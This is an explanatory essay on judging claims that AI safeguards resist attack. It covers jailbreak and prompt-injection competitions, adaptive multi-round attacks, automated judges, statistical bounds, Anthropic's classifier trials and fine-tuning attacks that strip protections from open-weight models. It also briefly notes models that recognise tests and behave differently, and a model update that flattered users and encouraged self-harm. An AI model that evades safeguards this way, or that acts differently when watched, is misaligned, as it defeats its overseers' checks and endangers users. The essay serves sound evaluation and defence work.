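Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, some of which had no defence, to provide a comparison. The participants defeated every challenge, although the organisers hadn't told them which defences they might be facing. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. This is good evidence that automated search alone can miss bypasses. It doesn't show that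 a typical human tester is better than automated search, because the human figure combines the results of a large group.

Often only a few percent of submissions succeeded, and for one model protected by MELON the rate was 0.4%. Even at that rate, if 500 people each made one independent attempt, the chance of at least one success would be about 87% (1 − 0.996^500).

Rates per submission can mislead in other ways. On five of the six models, a higher share of submissions succeeded in the challenge with the PromptGuard filter than in the one without it. On one model the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks things is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much. The two challenges probably attracted different people, or the same people with different amounts of practice.

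### Cost, access and layers

The study of the 12 defences supports the conclusion that the original evaluations were too weak to justify their near-zero figures. It doesn't show that every AI safeguard will fail, because the team selected well-known defences rather than a random sample of the safeguards in use.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences worked, not how much it would cost to defeat them. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a group of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in a day. This is a fair objection to the word "tamper-proof". But a company worried about casual attackers might be happy with a safeguard that takes a day of expensive computing to defeat. That company needs to know how much an attack would cost, which the study wasn't designed to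 measure.

In the automated attacks on the four filters, the program could also see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which some real attackers can't. The vendor's second claim about the example system concerns a customer who can't see the scores and has 40 hours and 10,000 messages. A success rate above 90% under easier conditions doesn't refute that claim, but it is a good reason not to accept the claim based on a static test.

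The team evaluated each defence in isolation, whereas many products combine several. The paper does say that the attacks continued to work "even when multiple guardrails are combined", but the success rates in the table are for single defences. Nor can anyone work out how well a combination performs from the results for its parts. Suppose a filter stops 90% of a set of attacks and the model refuses 90% of the same set:

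- If the two fail independently, 1% of the attacks get past both.
- If they fail on exactly the same attacks, 10% get through.
- If they never fail on the same attack, none do.

A static test of both layers together would measure how many of a fixed set of attacks defeat both. An adaptive attacker will look for more attacks that do, so the share that succeeds may be much higher in use than in the test. A layered system could still be much harder to defeat than any of its parts, particularly if one layer closes the accounts of people who keep trying. To find out, testers have to attack the system with all its layers switched on.

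Testers can then report how much effort a successful attack took. For example, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes how long testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. The time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, or roughly 40-fold, although every system tested was still vulnerable to some bypass. Both findings matter to a buyer, because the safeguards had become much better at stopping people who give up quickly, but a skilled team could still defeat them within a working day or so.

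### The same pattern in image classifiers

The same problem had already arisen in image recognition, where a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a network mislabel it. Many teams have published defences against such changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven disrupted the calculation that standard attack programs use to guide their search, so the programs failed to find misleading pictures that still existed. With better programs, the team completely circumvented six of the seven and partly circumvented the other. It kept to the threat model in each original paper, so the developers couldn't object that the attacks fell outside what their defences were meant to stop.

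The other two defences did not rely on this weakness. One of them trains a network on pictures altered to fool it, and that network still classified 47% of pictures from a standard collection correctly under attack. Athalye and colleagues said their experiments did not invalidate the developers' claims. The developers had claimed only a limited kind of robustness and had carried out all the checks for this weakness that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

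One of these checks, running the attack without limits, is useful for any red-team exercise. An attacker who can change a picture without limit can always succeed, for instance by replacing a cat with a dog. If an attack program fails even then, something is wrong with the program, and its failures under stricter limits are very little evidence that the defense works. The vendor of the example system could run a similar check by switching off the filter. If the testers can't get harmful text out of the unfiltered model, their failure with the filter on isn't evidence that the filter works.

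Developers soon started to report adaptive tests, but these were often inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented 13 more defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the team concluded that attackers have to tailor their attacks carefully to each defence. A vendor who says that its testers were adaptive should therefore be able to explain what the testers changed after studying the safeguard.

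### Fifteen rounds instead of one

The number of attempts can matter as much as the attacker's skill. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested language models against one another in 21 scenarios. The defending model had a task and a rule, such as never revealing a certain password. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds to make it break the rule, and could see the results of its earlier attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests.

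| Defending model | Attack success after 1 round | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have made two of the models look invulnerable. The rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computation, so even the higher figures are not an upper limit.

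More rounds might help an attacker because it gets more chances, or because it learns from its mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran three of the scenarios with two kinds of attacker, both with 15 attempts. Attackers that could remember their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without that memory won none, so learning mattered a great deal, at least in those scenarios. A red-team report that gives only the number of attempts therefore omits whether the attacker could learn from them. This matters because 10,000 unrelated messages may be a weaker test than a few hundred from an attacker who adapts to the results.

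Another experiment helps explain why static tests find so little. Jain and colleagues saved the attempts from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The attempts succeeded again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% against the other two models. Static tests usually consist of attacks developed against other systems, so a safeguard may resist most of them just because nobody designed them to defeat it.

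The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In a larger follow-up on protecting a password, Opus lost 30 of 60 contests and Gemini lost three. In a scenario about forged authority, Gemini lost 26 of 60 and Opus lost none. Opus's overall rate of 7.9% would badly mislead a customer who mainly needs an assistant to keep passwords secret, so the vendor should report results for each kind of harm.

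In the main contests, the defending model started each round with no memory of earlier ones, as it would if an attacker kept opening new conversations. When the researchers gave it that memory in some of the scenarios, the success rate fell from 57% to 31%. Whether a product keeps such a memory depends on how the vendor sets it up, so testers need the system as deployed.

Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario in the benchmark had only five contests, and the models had no real tools to misuse. The attacking models may also have refused to try some attacks that a human would try. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments on memory and replay are more likely to remain useful because they compare ways of testing rather than products.

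### Who decides whether an attack worked

Every attack success rate depends on a judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. Automated judges make mistakes in both directions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect on the reported rate in the simplest case, when there is one attempt per goal:

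expected reported rate = r × a + f × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, r is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

Suppose that 1% of attacks on the filter succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. The expected reported rate is 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85%, nearly six times too high. A judge that misses most successes has the opposite effect. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses, and found that three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. At the lowest of these rates, with no false alarms, a vendor could in good faith report a true success rate of 20% as 1.2%.

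In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four automated judges did even worse, scoring on average only slightly better than chance on 6,642 responses labelled by people. Another automated judge had already flagged all of these responses as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, so the finding applies to difficult cases. Those cases also determine whether a low reported success rate is accurate. The simplest remedy is for people to check a sample of the verdicts, including some attacks that the judge marked as failures. Nasr and colleagues manually verified every attack they counted, after one of their programs learned to earn high scores without achieving anything useful.

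Even if every response is judged correctly, a red-team exercise can mislead because it uses the wrong requests or compares attacks unfairly. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that an earlier study had used to test OpenAI's rules on political activities. Complying with seven of them would have been a borderline case, and complying with two would have broken no rule. They also found a study that compared two attack methods by giving one 392 attempts per request and the other a single attempt. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time, so the comparison is very weak evidence about which method is better.

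When the safeguard is the model's own good behaviour, red-team results are weaker evidence because recent models often recognise tests, and this weakens any evidence that rests on how a model chooses to act. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The effect doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

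### A checklist for red-team reports

A customer can find most of these faults without any technical skill, as long as the report contains the necessary details.

| Item | What the report should state | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Whom the testers were imitating and what they were trying to achieve | The testers imitated curious customers, but the vendor promises protection against criminals |
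| Access | What the testers knew about the design and what they could see during the test | The safeguard held only because its design was secret |
| Hours and money | Time, spending and number of attempts, in total and for each goal | The test ended before the attackers had time to learn |
| Who attacked | How many people and programs took part, with what skills, and who paid them | The testers were inexperienced, or all of them thought alike |
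| How success was judged | The exact criterion, the judge, and how often people disagreed with it | The judge missed real bypasses or counted harmless replies |
| What was out of scope | Any languages, file types, tools or safeguards that the test left out | The testers attacked something different from the product |
| Whether failures were published | Every exercise the vendor ran, with the number of bypasses in each | The vendor published only its best result |

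The last item matters because a vendor can run several exercises and publish only the most favorable. Suppose a safeguard is weak enough that each exercise has a 50% chance of finding a bypass. If the vendor runs five independent exercises, there is a 97% chance that at least one finds nothing, and the vendor can publish only that one. It can report the others without publishing the attacks, since counts, dates and types of harm are enough to show that it hasn't hidden anything.

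Suppose the customer asks the example system's vendor how it arrived at its figure of 0.3%. The 2,000 attacks came from a public collection. Two contractors who knew nothing about the filter sent each attack once, in English, over two days. A language model judged the replies. The exercise excluded pasted documents, and the vendor won't say whether it ran any others.

Given these answers, the vendor can claim only that the current filter blocks nearly all the attacks in one public collection, and even that assumes the judge was accurate. The test will be useful for checking later versions, but it is little evidence that at most 1 in 20 skilled customers could succeed within 40 hours. The six recorded successes also count against the brochure's "cannot be bypassed", unless all of them were the judge's mistakes.

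A direct test of the 1-in-20 claim would be much more expensive. If the vendor recruited 100 attackers for up to 40 hours each and paid them $100 an hour, the wages could reach $400,000. The vendor could reduce the bill by running an automated search first, fixing whatever it finds, and hiring people only when the search stops finding bypasses. The number of people needed then depends on how much a customer can conclude if none of them finds a bypass.

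## Working out what it means when no bypass was found

Suppose the vendor of the example system pays for the expensive test. It recruits skilled customers and gives each of them 40 hours and 10,000 messages, and none gets usable instructions for a listed poison past the filter. The vendor had claimed that at most 1 in 20 such attackers would succeed. How well this result supports the claim depends largely on how many attackers took part.

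If exactly 1 attacker in 20 could succeed, each recruit would have a 95% chance of failing. Ten recruits would all fail about 60% of the time (0.95^10), so a clean result from ten is weak evidence. Fifty-nine recruits would all fail just under 5% of the time. The vendor therefore needs 59 recruits, who would cost up to $236,000 at $100 an hour, for a clean result to be unlikely if the claim is false. A plan that allows for one success needs 93 recruits.

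### The bound after zero successes

The same reasoning works for any kind of trial. Let p be the probability that a single trial defeats the safeguard. The chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

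| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A filter that stopped all 1,000 test requests might still let through 3,000 of the next million. To lower the upper bound on the bypass rate to one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a bypass, and no number of trials lowers it to zero.

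The "95%" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they are a random sample of the use the claim covers, and that the judge detects every successful bypass. A thousand requests made by rewording ten originals probably provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

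### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers who build flight computers ran into this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

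Developers had hoped to save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) came to a similar view of critical software in general, that the required reliability is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve, and even more often of what anyone can demonstrate. More than thirty years later, in the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong". In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software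 Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) more optimistically argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.14 million years of testing shrinks to about 16 months. They doubted this would help with flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

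A text filter is a better candidate, because the vendor can run many copies at once. If each trial takes ten seconds, 100 copies can complete three million trials in about three and a half days. But the vendor also has to judge the replies. At a minute each, people would need 50,000 hours to judge three million replies, so the vendor would have to trust an automated judge.

The vendor also can't avoid these trials by multiplying the miss rates of separate layers, because that assumes the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli found that experiments could not justify the same assumption about separately written programs at such low failure rates. The vendor would still need three million trials to confirm a combined rate of one in a million.

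### Why the bound fails against an attacker

Even with three million trials, the vendor learns only how the filter handles requests that arrive by chance. Suppose the filter fails on one request in ten million. A random test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly find no failures, and the bound of 0.3% will be correct for ordinary use. But an attacker who finds one of the failing requests can keep sending it and succeed almost every time. The bound doesn't limit how quickly someone can find such a request, and an adaptive attacker can find one much faster than random testing would.

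This is one reason to count attackers instead of messages, as the vendor's claim does. If the 59 recruits are like a random draw from the people who will attack the filter, the calculation applies to those people. But real attackers don't stay independent for long. Once one of them posts a working method online, the others can copy it without any skill, and the share who succeed may jump from nearly none to nearly all.

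### A test of four leading models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested how well four companies' models resist requests for help with weapons and cyber attacks. The team built its attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, which the team calls variants. A program picked 1,000 variants with random components, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

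The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain. Running every variant on every request would have been too expensive, so the team first screened each variant on eight requests per domain, then tested those that passed on 24. Only variants that passed both screens were tested on the full set.

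| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate the rule of three. If the 1,000 variants had been a simple random sample from a space of 100 million, finding no universal jailbreaks would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of variants that are universal jailbreaks, so up to about 300,000 could still work.

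The team actually spread the random variants evenly over 23 core strategies, with 43 or 44 for each, and chose the other components at random. If each strategy accounts for a similar number of combinations, the answer is still about 300,000. But a strategy that produced no successes in 43 trials could still work in almost 7% of its combinations. If that strategy made up half of the space, more than three million working variants could remain.

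The results for the other two models show how far a random sample can underestimate an expert's success. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert's. On Grok 4.5, the figures were 6.3% and 77%. The expert simply left out techniques that rarely work, and didn't tailor the variants to either model.

These successes also make the results where no bypass was found more convincing. The same set of attacks found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other models, so broken tools can't explain its failure against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards of those two models were stronger against this kind of attack.

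Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks that search against the live model because running them on this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The omission matters because the AI Security Institute had announced in February 2026 an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The two models that held were released after that announcement, so it doesn't show that the technique works on them.

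The team doesn't claim to have proved either model secure. The technical report says the result "does not guarantee security", and FAR.AI's plain-language summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls it "not a certificate of safety". The summary adds that FAR.AI held some attacks back.

### Correcting for a judge that misses successes

A clean result may also mean that the judge overlooked something. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against people's labels on 600 responses, and after a second review of the disagreements they found that it had missed 23.6% of the true successes. If a judge recognises only 76.4% of successes, the chance that a trial produces a recorded success is 0.764p instead of p. The upper bound becomes:

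p ≈ 3 / (0.764 × n) ≈ 3.9 / n

For 1,000 trials, this raises the bound from 0.3% to 0.39%. For FAR.AI's 100 million combinations, the number that might work would rise from 300,000 to about 390,000.

This correction is probably too small for universal jailbreaks, because the 23.6% applies to single responses, whereas a universal jailbreak has to pass a threshold over many of them. Suppose a variant works on 90% of the requests in a domain. The judge would count about 69% of the requests as successes, including its rare false alarms (2.3% of failures), so the variant would usually miss the 75% threshold. To score 75% on average, it would have to work on about 98% of the requests.

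The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the judge's misses may cluster in certain domains or techniques. Its miss rate ranged from 11% in cyber to 33% in biology. All the true successes in the sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The team also checked 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but found no true successes, so the judge's miss rate for those two models is unknown. The comparison between the four models is still fairly safe, since judging errors are unlikely to explain a difference between hundreds of successes and none, but the zeros themselves are less certain.

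### How likely was the test to find a hole?

The rule of three is about how often an attack works. A customer may simply want to know how likely it is that the safeguard has a serious hole, now that the test has found nothing. That depends on how likely a hole was before the test and on the test's power, which is the probability that it would find a hole if there were one.

If 90 of 100 products have a hole, a weak test that finds 20% of the holes catches 18 products and passes the other 72, along with the 10 sound ones. Of the 82 products that pass, 72 have a hole. A clean result therefore lowers the customer's estimate of the chance that a product has a hole only from 90% to 88%.

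A strong test that finds 90% of the holes would catch 81 products. Only 19 would pass, of which 9 have a hole, or 47%. In general, if h is the probability of a hole beforehand and d is the power of the test, the probability after a clean result is:

h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

Starting at 90% is reasonable. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. Johnston's team likewise defeated all 244 seals it tested. A clean result would lower the probability of a hole from 90% to 5% only if the test could find more than 99% of holes.

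Few red-team reports include an estimate of the test's power, but vendors can get a rough figure by planting weaknesses. For example, an engineer could prepare ten versions of the filter, each with a different weakness, and give them to testers who don't know where to look. If the testers find two of the ten, the power is roughly 20%. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so this method is better for showing that a test is weak than that it is strong.

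Repeating a test can also help. If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding a hole, the probability that all ten miss it is 11%, so together they are about as good as the strong test. But teams that have read the same papers and use the same tools will tend to miss the same things, and a tenth team may add almost nothing.

### Anthropic's two trials in 2025

In early 2025 Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak for a new safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. Within two weeks, it reported that someone had found one. The safeguard was a pair of learned filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on examples that language models had generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

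*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, and about 183 took an active part. They were offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. The researchers told them how the system was built. The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

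None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. But nine reports answered more than six questions at that level of detail, so harmful information got through even though no universal jailbreak was found. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that a method that works on some of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps" in the protection.

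That objection is fair, although Sharma and colleagues had a partial answer. They thought many of the high-scoring outputs were less useful than they looked, because participants had learned to satisfy the grading system with long, rambling replies. Under a stricter test that required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no participant got more than six questions answered, even with all their reports combined.

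One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a deployment mistake that let users receive up to 128 more word fragments after the filter had flagged the output. The researchers didn't count this against the filter, because it had detected the harmful text, but they said it showed that testing the surrounding software is important too. A customer buying the complete system would have good reason to count it as a bypass.

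The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The example vendor promises to block at most 1 harmless reply in 200, so a filter like this would exceed that limit even if nobody attacked it.

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. If the demonstration had ended after five days, it would have been a second clean result.

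The two outcomes are less contradictory than they seem. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, finding none in 4,720 hours gives an upper bound of 3 per 4,720 hours, or about 2.3 in 3,700 hours. One or two successes in the demonstration would therefore have been compatible with the first trial even if the two systems had been equally strong.

The demonstration also had different questions and participants, who quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough. Real attackers would have to find this out for themselves, perhaps by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic left the filters unchanged during the demonstration, whereas in a live service it could have responded to attacks as they appeared. In a later review, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic wrote that the filters "came close" to preventing universal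 jailbreaks, which seems a reasonable description.

### Measuring the effort instead

The UK testers bypassed every system they attacked, but some took much more effort than others. The AI Security Institute compares two models, released six months apart, that it tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert defeated the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new method. The 40-fold rise that the UK government announced is based on this comparison. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

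The figure compares two models on one kind of harm, so it doesn't show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the Institute's red team said that one model's safeguards took about five hours to bypass for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had invested heavily in protecting against biological misuse. A more capable model also isn't necessarily harder to bypass. In data from a public competition, the AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

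This team can still get past the safeguards on more recent models quickly. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the Institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the newest version of ChatGPT.

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who had their tools and tried variants at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 and $278 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models without a recorded success, they replaced the zero success rate with the upper bound from the rule of three, which put the cost at more than $14,200.

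The $14,200 figure is a kind of average, although they describe it as the least that an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. If variants worked as often as the bound allows, a random search would cost $14,200 on average, and about 63% of attackers would succeed for less. An expert also wouldn't search at random. The dollar figures are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would pay.

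Any measure of effort mainly describes the first discovery of a bypass. After that, other people may be able to reuse the method in minutes, as the Institute's expert did with the earlier model. New tools can also suddenly make discovery easier, so a figure of seven hours needs a date and a description of the testers.

Even so, the vendor of the example system would learn more from how long each tester took to break the filter than from whether anyone did. Suppose 20 testers attack the filter for up to 40 hours each, and three get through, after 12, 25 and 38 hours. That doesn't quite refute the claim that at most 1 attacker in 20 succeeds, because three or more successes would happen about 8% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 20. But the times show that nobody got through in the first working day and that 17 testers had still not succeeded after a full week's work. The vendor should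 record those 17 as "more than 40 hours", because leaving them out would give an average of 25 hours and make the filter look weaker than it is.

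## Testing safeguards when the attacker holds the model's weights

The vendor in our example has so far kept its language model on its own servers. Suppose it now releases the assistant as an open-weight model, which lets anyone download the trained parameters, or weights, and run them at home, but still calls the assistant "tamper-proof" in its brochure.

Most of the safeguards stop working once an attacker has downloaded the model. Someone who runs it at home can leave out the learned filter and the tool-call program. The vendor can no longer see the messages, limit their number, close an account or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more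 than 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines.

Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and the attacker can change those too. Attackers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the weights slightly after a small batch of examples, so researchers often measure the length of an attack in steps.

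Someone who can afford to train a similar model from scratch has no reason to attack the safeguarded one. A vendor can therefore claim, at most, that removing the safeguard costs about as much as building the model. None of the safeguards described below comes close to being that expensive to remove.

### A claim of 5,000 steps

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set out to build a safeguard that would survive fine-tuning. Earlier work had shown that a handful of steps could remove ordinary refusal training. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that other training has already made ignorant of a dangerous subject, or at least apparently ignorant. It then repeats this procedure 750 times:

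1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back.
2. Measure how much the attacker recovers.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, while preserving the model's performance on harmless text.

The adjustment is a compromise. The program tries to minimise this sum, in which the numbers a and b determine how much each aim counts:

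a × knowledge recovered by the simulated attacks + b × loss of usefulness

The team measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions themselves are harmless, but people who can answer them probably have more dangerous knowledge too. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without the safeguard and 28.1% with it. After attacks that mostly lasted 500 steps, the protected model scored 35.2% on average, while models protected by four other methods went back up to at least 61%. The safeguard also lowered the model's score on a separate test of general knowledge, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

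The 35.2% figure is an average over 26 attacks, which is a poor guide when the attacker needs only one that works. If 25 attacks had left the score at 32% and the last had restored it to 70%, the average would still have been below 34%. The team published the results for each attack and acknowledged that the safeguard resisted some kinds of fine-tuning less well than others.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise. They report that TAR's developers originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 training steps, after tests with 28 simulated attackers. Qi and colleagues ran three of those attacks five times each, using the developers' own code and published model and varying only the random choices that the program makes during training.

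The developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the unprotected model's score. The original figures lay within the range of the five runs, so there is no sign of misreporting. But results vary by chance between runs, and an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get a higher score. RepNoise had the same problem. Small changes to the training settings, or a switch to standard training software, also made the attacks more reliable.

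The retest found faults unrelated to fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues changed the format of the questions given to an early TAR model, its score rose from about 25% to more than 45%. The developers had meanwhile found a mistake in their training data and released a second version, which didn't have this weakness. But the second version often answered innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It solved 4.8% of school maths problems in one test, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. The developers' own test of general knowledge had shown a much smaller drop in performance.

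In the current version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues cite the retest and claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" by 26 attackers, which is a smaller claim than the original and easier to defend. Qi and colleagues suggest that a safeguard which can't stop a determined attacker may still make an attack harder, or protect customers who would otherwise accidentally remove a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for ordinary work. A developer can make these narrower claims, provided it states them explicitly.

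### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

TAR suppresses knowledge that a model has already acquired. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep models from learning it. The team, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without most of the text related to biological threats.

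The filtering was fairly crude. In the stricter of two versions, a program deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a learned classifier could readmit some of these documents towards the end of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the team observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

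They then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million word fragments. The models still resisted the attack. Earlier methods had consistently failed within several hundred steps, so this was more than a tenfold improvement. The result is an average over only four attack runs.

O'Brien and colleagues also improved the measurement. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so the 45% that Qi and colleagues obtained by changing the format could partly reflect good guessing. Scores above 60% are harder to explain that way. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other language models could answer correctly from the options alone, which left 868.

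They call their safeguards "useful – but not unbreakable". One reason is that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at roughly $200, or about $6 for each of the 34 processor-hours. Anyone with the equipment and skill for 100 steps can probably manage thousands more.

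Finding the right text to train on may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on their questions and documents, and O'Brien and colleagues think a genuinely dangerous collection could be harder to assemble. They don't know how much text an attacker would need, so there is some reason for optimism, but the difficulty hasn't been measured yet.

The experiment used models that were small and weak by the standards of the time, and its questions were only a stand-in for dangerous ability. A stronger attack might have succeeded. Other developers may not get the same result. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss.

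### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A model may give a wrong answer because its weights don't contain the right one, or because it was trained not to give it. These cases can look identical in a test before release, but they differ under fine-tuning. An attacker only has to uncover knowledge that is still in the weights, but has to find knowledge that was never there from another source and train the model on it.

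O'Brien and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes these cases. They compared the filtered models with models that had a defence called Circuit Breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. They fine-tuned both kinds on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology. The models with Circuit Breaking soon started answering the biology questions again. They couldn't have learned the answers from the articles, so the knowledge must still have been in the models. The filtered models' scores didn't change. This test is inexpensive to run, and a vendor who claims to have removed knowledge from a model should be able to show the result.

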